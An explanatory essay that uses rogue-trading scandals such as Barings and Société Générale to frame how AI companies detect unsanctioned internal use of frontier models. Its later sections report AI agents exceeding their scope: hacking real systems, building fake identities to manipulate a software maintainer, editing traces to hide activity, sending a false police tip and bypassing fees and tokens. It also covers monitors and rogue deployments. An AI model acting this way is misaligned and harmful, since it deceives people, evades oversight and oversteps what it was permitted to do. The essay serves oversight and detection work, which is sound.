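# What rogue trader scandals teach about detecting unsanctioned internal use of frontier AI models

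## Rogue trading and the controls meant to stop it

Rogue trading is trading by an employee beyond what the firm has authorized, usually hidden by false records. The rogue trader has a real job, a real login and permission to trade, but breaks the terms of that permission by betting on markets when the job is to avoid such bets, or by holding far more than the firm allows. The trader need not steal anything. Jérôme Kerviel's trading cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, but *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, found no sign that he had embezzled anything. The best-known rogue trader is Nick Leeson, whose losses in Singapore brought down Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, in February 1995.

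A company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, faces a similar detection problem when it runs thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as code, files and the internet. The company granted the access that each run uses, and it knows about the runs mainly through records that the people and agents doing the work help produce. The few runs that go beyond what anyone approved can therefore look much like the rest.

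### One futures trade, from order to settlement

A futures contract commits one side to buy and the other to sell on a later date at a price agreed today. If a share index stands at 5,000 points and each point is worth €10, one contract on the index moves in value like €50,000 of shares. Suppose a bank has sold its clients a product that pays them more as the index rises. The bank loses money on that product when the index goes up, so its trader buys 100 contracts, equivalent to €5 million of shares, whose gains will cover what the bank owes. This purchase is a hedge, a holding that gains when another loses. A trader's position is what he currently holds or owes, which determines what the bank gains or loses when prices move. The hedge brings the net position close to zero. Without it, the bank would have a directional position, which is a bet on which way the market will move.

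A trader in the bank's front office sends a buy order to the exchange, perhaps through a broker. The exchange matches it with someone else's sell order and keeps a record of the deal. The trader or an assistant enters a separate record in the bank's trading system, giving the product, quantity, price, date and counterparty (whoever is on the other side). The bank calculates its risk and profit starting from that entry.

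The payments also leave a record. The exchange's clearing house, which guarantees that both sides pay, asks the bank for margin, which is money deposited against possible losses. At €5,000 a contract, for example, the margin on 100 contracts is €500,000. If the index drops 50 points the next day, the contracts lose €50,000 and the bank has to pay that in as well.

The middle office checks positions and profits. At Allfirst, the American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB) where the currency trader John Rusnak lost $691.2 million, a risk control officer in the middle office reported on whether traders kept within their limits, according to Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). A limit is the largest position or risk that a trader or desk may take without further permission. Some limits cap the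 net position. The cap was €125 million for Kerviel's desk. Kweku Adoboli's London desk at the Swiss bank UBS could hold $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. Other limits cap an estimated loss. Allfirst's software generated 1,000 possible sets of currency prices, calculated the profit or loss under each, and took the tenth-worst result as the desk's "value at risk", a loss that the bank would expect to exceed about one time in a hundred.

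Banks separately check profit and loss, the change in the value of everything a trader holds. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the FSA's successor, describes this check at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie. Each trader submitted an estimate at the end of the day, and a product control team compared it with the result implied by the positions in the trading system.

The back office confirms, settles and records trades. It confirms a trade by asking the counterparty whether it has the same deal on its books, and settles it by exchanging the money or securities due. Much of the work is reconciliation, which means checking two records of the same activity for differences. Macquarie's operations staff did this daily for futures, comparing the trading system, which traders filled in, with a clearing system that took its data directly from the exchanges. A mismatch between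 the records is called a break. Breaks are routine, such as when somebody mistypes a price or books a trade the next morning. The example has no breaks. The clients' product expires, the trader sells the 100 contracts, and the clearing house returns the margin, which ends the trade.

Banks divide trading and control duties in different ways. Société Générale kept its middle and back offices in one operations division, whose trading assistants entered trades for the traders and also made the first checks on those trades. UBS organised its controls into three lines of defence, a scheme widely used outside banking too. The first line was desk supervisors and the operations staff who verified and settled trades, the second was the finance, risk and compliance departments, and the third was internal audit.

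### How a false trade makes a bet look hedged

Now suppose the same trader, whose limit is €10 million, buys 2,000 contracts with no client product behind them, a €100 million bet on a rising market. To hide the bet, he enters a fictitious trade, one that no real counterparty has agreed to. He records it as a sale of the same size at the same price, in the form of a forward, which is a private version of a future that two firms agree between themselves and no exchange records. The bank's system offsets the €100 million sold against the €100 million bought and shows a net position of zero, which is within the limit. If the index then falls 3%, to 4,850, the real contracts lose €3 million, the fictitious sale shows a gain of €3 million, and the reported result is zero. The same method hides profits, and at the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding about €1.5 billion of gains.

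When the trader sells the real contracts, the €3 million loss becomes final, and the forward alone would look like a bet in the other direction. He can replace it with a pair of fictitious trades, buying 2,000 contracts at 4,850 and selling 2,000 at 5,000. The pair leaves his position unchanged and adds €3 million to his reported profits. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades by Kerviel that offset real positions, and another 115 transactions that used mismatched prices to hide gains or losses he had already made.

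The false entry has no real buyer behind it. The clearing house still takes €3 million in cash from the bank, but nobody pays the bank a matching €3 million, and if the back office asks the supposed buyer to confirm the trade, the buyer will deny it. The trader therefore has to cancel or change the entry before anyone asks. Kerviel favoured trades that the back office would not try to confirm for some time, and he cancelled and replaced them before it did.

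Unauthorised trading is much easier to hide when honest business looks similar. Leeson, Rusnak and Kerviel all worked, or claimed to work, in arbitrage, which means buying one thing and selling a nearly identical one at a slightly different price. The two sides offset each other, so there is little market risk, but the price differences are so small that a trader may need many large deals to earn anything from them, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). Leeson's authorised task was arbitrage between the futures exchanges of Singapore and Osaka. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) treats the very large, supposedly riskless positions in that business as camouflage, because his managers expected the heavy trading and large margin calls they saw.

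### Six cases

The main inquiry into Barings was by the Board of Banking Supervision, which set out its findings in *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, presented them to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) wrote the first report on National Australia Bank (NAB), where four currency-options traders hid their losses. The NAB figures below come from The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*, which reports PwC's findings.

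| Case | Loss | Duration | How it came to light | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £827m; £927m with the cost of closing all positions | About 2½ years, from 1992 | Discovery in February 1995, too late to save the bank | Board of Banking Supervision, for the Chancellor; two Price Waterhouse consultants, for Singapore's finance ministry |
| Allfirst, 2002 | $691.2m | From about 1997 to February 2002 | A back-office supervisor saw trades without confirmations; the supposed counterparties had no record of them | Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, for AIB's board |
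| National Australia Bank, 2004 | A$360m | Up to three months undetected | Junior staff alerted management | PwC, for the bank; separately, the Australian regulator APRA |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9bn | 2005 to January 2008, on a massive scale from early 2007 | Staff calculating the bank's capital requirements queried eight trades; the bank then contacted the supposed counterparty | Société Générale's own inspectors, with PwC reviewing their work |
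| UBS, 2011 | $2.3bn | June to September 2011 (the period the regulator examined) | UBS became aware on 14 September 2011 | An independent investigator, at the request of the British and Swiss regulators; the FSA |
| Macquarie, London branch, fined 2024 | $57.8m | 20 months, June 2020 to February 2022 | A routine risk report showed a breach of a limit; the trader confessed the next day | The FCA, drawing on the bank's own analysis of the trades |

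Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss is a net figure. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing Kerviel's last position, then subtracted his hidden profit from 2007. The UBS dates mark the months in which the FSA found breaches of its rules, and the unauthorised trading may have begun at a different time.

In several cases most of the damage came late. Rusnak's cumulative loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million at the end of 2000 and $674 million at the end of 2001. Leeson had lost a little over £20 million by the end of 1993 and over £200 million by the end of 1994. He lost the rest in the next eight weeks, and the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of the eventual gross losses fell on a single day. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if the losses had been discovered at the end of 1994. The value of a check therefore depends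 heavily on how soon somebody acts on it. These cases may not be typical, however, because a fraud that grows explosively is more likely to surface and attract an official inquiry than one that stays small.

### Who commissioned the inquiries

Three of the six banks chose their own investigators. At Société Générale, the Executive Committee gave the job to the bank's General Inspection department on 24 January 2008. Its team of more than forty people had full access to the trading systems, which is why their report is so exact about individual trades and e-mails. Their conclusions on failed controls covered only Kerviel's desk and its immediate surroundings, so they were unlikely to dwell on the bank's leadership. They found that his direct manager had supervised him weakly and that control staff had mostly followed procedures that left gaps. The criminal investigation also took priority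 over the bank's own. In February the inspectors reported no sign of collusion. By May they had found indications that a trading assistant had helped Kerviel, but they could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. They also could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left the bank. As outside checks, PwC reviewed the work for a committee of the board, and the French banking supervisor sent in its own team.

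AIB's board brought in a law firm, Wachtell Lipton, and a consultancy, Promontory Financial Group, and gave them 30 days to investigate. They interviewed about 55 current and former employees but could not compel testimony. Rusnak refused to talk to them, and they did not interview the external auditors. They called their report preliminary. They bluntly criticized Allfirst's treasury and found no evidence that anyone outside it had known of the fraud. Their explanation rests partly on Rusnak having been "unusually clever and devious". That description is convenient for the board, and it is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that one of his tricks was so inelegant that he sometimes left the same false figure in place for three days.

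At NAB, the inquiry's independence was disputed publicly. Catherine Walter, a director, objected that PwC was not independent in a letter to her fellow directors, which an Australian parliamentary committee later published (Walter, 2004). She wrote that PwC had earned over $17 million from the bank in the previous year, had helped to plan its internal audits, and had told the board's audit committee in 2002 why the circumstances of the Allied Irish case did not apply to NAB. PwC was also reporting to the board's risk committee, which had been responsible for risk while more than 90% of the losses built up. These are one director's claims, and the board did not accept her conclusion, although it hired another accountancy firm, Deloitte, to review areas where PwC had a conflict. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) later produced its own report, which matched many of PwC's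 findings, according to *NAB releases Apra report*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. This agreement is good evidence that the bank's internal controls failed, but it does less to answer Walter's complaint, which was about how PwC's drafts treated the directors.

The Board of Banking Supervision, which conducted the Barings inquiry, had an interest in its findings because it was attached to the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings. Clarke therefore asked the board's independent members to examine the regulators' role separately, with experts from outside the Bank. They criticised the Bank for an error of judgement and for taking almost two years to restore a limit on large exposures, but saw no need for fundamental change in British regulation. Gordon Brown, for the opposition, told the Commons that the regulatory system itself was now on trial. The board could not establish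 Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he declined to co-operate and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. Singapore's finance ministry, which had good reason to look closely at what the rest of the group had known, commissioned a second report from Michael Lim and Nicky Tan of Price Waterhouse. Lim and Tan found, as Risk.net reported in *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, that details of margin calls on all of Barings' Singapore trades had gone every day to Baring Securities, another company in the group.

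The public source for both UBS and Macquarie is an enforcement notice, a document in which a regulator justifies a fine. Both notices apply the rule that a firm must take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs, so they mostly cover defective controls and contain little about the traders' motives. Both banks settled early in return for a 30% reduction in the fine, so no tribunal tested the regulator's account of the facts. Adoboli, however, stood trial, and the jury convicted him on two counts of fraud but acquitted him on four of false accounting.

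## When internal use of an AI model is unsanctioned

Kerviel had permission to trade, but he used it for the wrong purpose, went far beyond his desk's limit and covered his trades with false entries. Similar questions separate approved from unapproved work with an AI model. Unsanctioned use means that a person or an agent uses a model outside the authority, purpose or scope that the organisation approved, and four tests help to identify it:

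- Who authorised the use, and did that person have the power to?
- For what purpose did they authorise it?
- Within what scope, meaning which model, safeguards, data, tools and outside systems, and for how long?
- Did anyone make a record at the time, from which somebody else could answer the other questions?

A use that fails on authority, purpose or scope is unsanctioned, however well staff document it, but a missing record does not always make a use unsanctioned. An engineer who forgets to log an approved job has made a clerical error, like a bank employee who mistypes a price. But if the organisation approves runs on condition that staff record them, a run that somebody keeps off the record has no valid approval. None of these tests depends on intent, so an investigator can compare a run with its approval without first deciding what the person intended, or whether an AI model has intentions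 at all.

Scope is the hardest test to apply. Kerviel's limit was a number, so a computer could compare his position with it. An agent's scope is usually a few sentences of instructions plus whatever the software blocks, and no instructions can list every action that a program with internet access could take. Several incidents below involve actions that nobody had explicitly forbidden.

Misuse by customers falls outside the definition. A customer who uses a public chatbot to help with a fraud breaks the terms of service, but the company never gave that customer a job or a login to its internal systems. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a separate problem because the thief can run the model on other computers, where the company has no logs to check. Permitted use can also go wrong. An authorised hedge can lose money, and an agent told to tidy a database can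 delete the wrong table without exceeding its permissions. A company needs to catch such mistakes too, but it will not find them by comparing the run with its approval, because the two match.

### Who uses models inside AI companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report notes that the internal version of a system may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the version sold to the public, and that little is publicly known about how companies use it. A wider definition that covers any use inside the organisation that built or runs a model works better for detecting unsanctioned use, because staff and agents can exceed their permission with a public model too.

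Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since described its own practice. Besides its employees, outside evaluators and some partners get access to models before release. The evaluators often test them with reduced safeguards. Inside the company, AI agents write code, change infrastructure and run analyses for researchers. Anthropic also has pre-release models attack its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where it runs risky work, to find weak points.

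Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, describes what the company monitors. Software reviews the records of internal coding agents after they have finished. The most autonomous agents work inside sandboxes or under classifiers, which are programs that judge whether an action is acceptable, and an automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In August the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. An Anthropic risk document also lists informal monitoring during ordinary use as a safeguard. Before deploying agents more broadly inside the company, Anthropic conducts a 24-hour review of whether the model behaves as intended, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST.

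These are the company's own descriptions, and it does not say how much "most" leaves out. Anthropic conceded that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so an employee could fail the scope test without knowing it.

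A firm that only buys AI services may have less evidence of unsanctioned use. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company pastes customers' medical details into a personal chatbot account to get summaries. The summaries are for the firm's own work, but nobody approved the tool, and the data should not have gone to the chatbot's provider. The provider also has the only full record of the conversation and no reason to show it to the insurer.

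### When people exceed their permission

Suppose a researcher with approved access to an unreleased model spends a weekend using it to write software for a friend's start-up. A check on accounts and access rights would find nothing wrong, because the researcher has stayed within every technical permission. The use is unsanctioned because of its purpose. Purpose is difficult to see from outside, since code for the start-up looks much like code for work, just as Leeson's bets looked like arbitrage. A written purpose for each project at least gives a reviewer something to compare the work with. Some companies may be happy for staff to experiment privately. They should say so in writing, and the same weekend's work would then be sanctioned.

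Contractors who worked on Anthropic's models did something similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Their use was unsanctioned both because it had no assigned purpose and because they got the key through a flaw, without authority. Nobody took model weights, so this was not model theft. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

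Suppose a senior executive orders a run of an unreleased model, perhaps to prepare for a takeover, and tells the engineer to keep it out of the logs. Whether the run is sanctioned depends on what the executive has the power to approve, though the engineer may feel that the order settles the matter. If company rules let executives start projects but give them no say over logging, the run is unsanctioned both because the executive had no authority to keep it out of the logs and because it went unrecorded. If the rules let an executive waive logging without anyone else's approval, the run is formally sanctioned, and the fault lies in the rules, which leave the company no way to find out what that executive does with its models.

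Stix and colleagues want companies to adopt policies on who may use their most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, with tiers of access according to need. They also propose two oversight bodies to supervise internal deployment decisions and enforce those policies. One danger they have in mind is that somebody could use internal AI to build up power undetected. That worry applies more to an executive who secretly runs a model than to a researcher with a weekend project. The executive's use is also the kind an ordinary employee is least likely to report.

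A manager who learns that a team member has gone beyond an approval and says nothing has not approved the extra use, because approval has to come beforehand from someone with the power to give it. The use is still a breach, and the manager has also failed to escalate it, meaning to pass a warning to someone with more authority or independence. But months of silence start to look like permission, as they also do when banks tolerate breaches, and the team member could fairly argue that the written scope was no longer the real one. To avoid that argument, the manager has to report the breach or get the approval formally widened, with the change dated so that nobody can later present it as the original permission.

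### When agents exceed their permission

An agent can keep running after its approval ends without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose a team sets up an agent to repair failing software tests every night. The project ends and the team moves on, but the agent keeps running with the same access. It passes all four tests for sanctioned use until the project's last day, then fails on scope the next day because the approval covered only the life of the project. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour would find little, since the agent is doing exactly what it did before, but a simple search for runs past their end date would find it at once. If the approval never had an end date, it is a stretch to call the agent unsanctioned, and the approval needs fixing.

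A rogue deployment is more serious. It consists of one or more agents running inside a company without the monitoring and controls that apply to the company's other runs. A person could start one, and in principle so could an agent. A rogue deployment fails on authority, scope and record. The forgotten agent is not a rogue deployment as long as the company still monitors its logs. Anthropic has listed "persistent rogue internal deployments" among eight routes by which an AI model could in theory commit catastrophic sabotage, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*.

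The remaining case is an agent that works around a restriction while doing an approved task. The run has an owner, and the agent is still pursuing the task's purpose, though perhaps more persistently than anyone wanted. Whether the workaround is unsanctioned depends on the restriction. A password or a fee limits what the agent is allowed to access, but a tool's file-size limit may exist only because a programmer picked a convenient number. Someone reading the logs cannot always tell these two kinds of restriction apart.

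The cautious rule is to treat every restriction as part of the scope unless its owner says otherwise. This will flag many harmless workarounds, and reviewers who see too many may stop paying attention. It still seems the better rule for detection. Banks similarly flag every break, including those caused by typing errors, and work out afterwards which ones matter.

### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

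The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into, for instance to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in all, in virtual machines that kept them away from its other systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes two choices that mattered later: the institute left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do at full strength.

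In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents did reuse them. The human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

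AISI had authorised every run, and the agents were trying to solve the challenge it had set, so they pass on authority and purpose but fail on scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses "unsanctioned" in the same way, for actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. AISI had left part of that scope unstated. It had not told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents exceeded the scope in some runs with correct instructions as well.

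The fake identities are hard to describe as permitted use that went wrong, even if the rest of the episode could be described that way. An employer who gives staff internet access so they can download software does not have to add that they may not use it to deceive strangers, and it seems fair to read an agent's permission the same way.

The agent changed its traces on GitHub, much as Kerviel cancelled and replaced his entries, but AISI had its own transcripts and reconstructed the 19 actions by scanning them automatically and having experts read them. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was watching for it during the runs. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and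 stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The discovery was partly luck, because the monitor was meant to catch unusual traffic, not agents exceeding a task. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That is probably a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, the runs were not independent once agents began reusing accounts, and UK AISI had set unusually permissive conditions.

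Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation as a simulation to study why the model behaved as it did. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An agent's statement that it is within scope is therefore weak evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

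### Incidents that Anthropic found in old transcripts

In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. That prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Staff found those transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator.

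These four are closer to permitted use gone wrong than anything in the AISI case. The assigned task was to break into the targets, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment had left the connection open. The runs still exceeded their approved scope, because the approval covered simulated systems and the targets were real. Similarly, if a trader's practice terminal turned out to be connected to the exchange, the orders would be unauthorised even though the trader might be blameless.

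Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That result calls for some caution because the reviewer came from the same family of models as the agents under review. Still, Anthropic had the evidence of the January incident from the start, so the failure was in reviewing its records.

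### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases, this time from internal work as well as evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. "Unintended" is broader than "unsanctioned", since it could also cover an honest mistake made while acting within permission. The table lists the individual cases described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and in *Anthropic* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents.

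| Model | What it did | Limit it crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder | None that the instructions spelled out |
| A Claude model | Submitted forms on a government website | It should have stopped before submission |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ran commands on a university's server when it could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis | The server's security |
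| Claude Mythos 5 | Used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the server behind it | The token requirement |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Queried a state agency's database during a researcher's statistics project | The agency's fee |

All five fail on scope, although this is less obvious for the police tip. Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny reports that they did not forbid submitting forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site did not say what the killer looked like. It then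 sent the tip anonymously, with no contact details.

A ban on destructive submissions makes little sense if it allows false information that can waste detectives' time or point them at an innocent person, even though the model broke no instruction on a literal reading. Anthropic classes this as a case where Claude submitted a form "when it should not have". According to the company, Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task, without aiming to mislead anyone. That may well be right, and it matters for retraining the model, but the approval still did not cover the tip.

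The police department's website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them, Fortune reports. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the department on 7 October according to press reports, or on 8 October according to Anthropic. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Detection took most of that time, and reporting took only nine or ten days.

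The statistics project is closer to everyday staff use. A researcher gave Mythos 5 legitimate work, and the agent took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and obtained data without paying for it. An employer would probably treat this as misconduct if the researcher had done it by hand, but here the researcher may not have known. In the banking cases, the person who had permission broke the rules themselves. An agent can exceed the permission of someone who has followed the rules, so asking staff whether they have complied will not find every breach.

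Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the October cases minimal and said that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it began moving internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, which is encouraging, although the company already knew about those cases.

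Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for third-party verification. Google was less forthcoming about a security test in May, in which Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny notes that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

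## Separating the person who acts from the person who keeps the record

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both perform an act and control the record of it. *Not Just One Man*, a book chapter on the collapse of Barings, gives the example of a shop. If the person who works the till also banks the day's takings, and nobody else compares the deposit with the till receipts, that person can pocket £50 and write down £50 less. When someone else keeps the record, hiding the theft takes an accomplice or a second deception, though the rule does not stop anyone from stealing or exceeding their permission.

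According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the official inquiry into Barings concluded that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system. An AI company following this principle would not let the employee who starts an agent decide what goes into the log of its work.

### Leeson's two jobs

Barings sent Leeson to Singapore in 1992 to run the back office of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary that traded on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX). He soon became the subsidiary's head trader and general manager, and Barings left him in charge of the back office. He therefore had the final say on payments, confirmations, reconciliations, accounting entries and the reports of his own positions.

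He hid his unauthorised trades in an error account, number 88888. Firms use error accounts for trades that they cannot match straight away, for example when a clerk has bought ten contracts instead of selling them. Somebody investigates the mistake and clears it, and senior staff normally receive reports on the account. *Not Just One Man*, which draws on the official inquiry, describes how Leeson used his:

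1. In July 1992 the account went into two computer systems under different descriptions. The Singapore office's own system listed it as an error account, and SIMEX's system listed it as a client account of Barings in London.
2. Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports that the office sent electronically to London. Its details stayed in a separate file on margin payments, which London received.
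3. He traded between 88888 and the accounts that held his authorised arbitrage. SIMEX let a member firm act as both buyer and seller in such a "cross trade", provided that it first called out the price three times and no other member took it.
4. He told the settlement staff to change the price of the trade in Barings' books and to split it into several smaller trades, which made it look like a day's ordinary dealing. The new price put a profit in the arbitrage account and an equal loss in 88888.

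On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts on Japan's Nikkei share index from an arbitrage account at 18,950 points. The staff entered an average price of 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the 69-point difference moved about ¥240 million of profit to the arbitrage account. Five cross trades between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2.2 billion this way. Leeson also entered trades between the accounts that never took place on the exchange.

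A trader with no power over the back office could have made the cross trade, but he would have had to persuade someone independent to change the price. Leeson could order the change himself. He also signed off the reconciliation between Barings' records and SIMEX's, the check most likely to reveal a price of 18,950 in one set and 19,019 in the other.

The account's two descriptions also protected him. According to The Independent, staff and directors in Singapore believed that 88888 belonged to London, but nobody ever reported it to London. Either office could have resolved the confusion by asking the other to confirm who owned the account.

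### The August 1994 audit

In August 1994, six months before the collapse, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They did not know about the losses. They recommended that he stop supervising the back-office team, signing cheques, and signing off the SIMEX and bank reconciliations. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up all four duties "with immediate effect". According to *Not Just One Man*, Leeson never gave up any of them, and no senior manager in London checked.

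Senior managers still had time to act. They held meetings from October 1994, but these led to nothing, The Independent reported from an internal document. Losses at the end of January 1995 were only a quarter of the final figure, according to a report on the collapse also quoted in The Independent. The Singapore subsidiary's outside auditor, Coopers and Lybrand, judged its controls satisfactory for 1994. Clarke told the Commons that this judgment was hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation of duties (Hansard).

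An English court later treated the double role as a failure by Barings' directors too. It disqualified Andrew Tuckey from serving as a director for four years, Ronald Baker for six and Anthony Gamby for five. *Directors' Duties*, a University of Zurich case study of the judgment, lists Leeson's full control of both offices first among the things they failed to prevent. The judge held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise whoever carries it out.

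Jones gave an assurance about what Leeson would do, but Leeson kept his powers. Barings could have withdrawn Leeson's authority to sign cheques and then confirmed that the bank refused his signature. An AI company can do the equivalent more easily by revoking an employee's access to the logging system and having an auditor try the old login.

### Allfirst's checks relied on the trader

Allfirst had the separate offices that Barings lacked. Its treasury had a front, a middle and a back office, each with its own head, but all three heads reported to the treasurer, who was responsible for both trading profits and trading controls. In notes from March 2001, the executive in charge of risk assessment considered asking the chairman to put him in charge of the middle office, because the head of the front office had so much influence over it. The chairman did not recall any such conversation.

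Rusnak's main trick depended on the back office not confirming his trades. He dealt in options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price in return for a payment called a premium. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group found that he typically entered two fictitious options at once, both with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore. Allfirst supposedly sold one for a large premium and bought the other for the same amount, so no cash changed hands overall. The option it sold expired the same day, while the one it bought lasted about a month. By the end of the day, the liability had disappeared from the books, leaving an apparently valuable asset that hid his real losses.

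Two real options with such different lifetimes should have had different prices, but no Allfirst report listed the one-day options. A call to the supposed counterparty would also have exposed the trade, and bank policy required staff to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak forged confirmations. He mostly stopped in September 1998, apparently because he had persuaded a back-office employee that a pair of trades with no net payment did not need confirming. To confirm them, the employee would have had to phone Asia in the middle of the night. The employee said that more senior staff had agreed to skip these calls at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators could not verify his account, and the practice had begun well before then.

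Internal audit could also have caught this, but its sample was too small. In August 2000 the auditors checked the confirmations of 25 transactions, only one of which was a currency option. That option was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. Checking two options would have given them roughly a 75% chance of finding a false one.

The middle office had a similar problem with prices. Bank policy required it to value trades with exchange rates from a source independent of the traders, and for a time its staff checked printed rates from Reuters, a financial data service. In 2000 an analyst proposed a spreadsheet to save that work. Rusnak said he needed the rates too, and the analyst built a system that downloaded them from Reuters to Rusnak's computer and passed them from there to the other offices. In July a colleague from risk assessment noticed and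 wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she asked why the back office did not get its own rates, the analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for the data feed.

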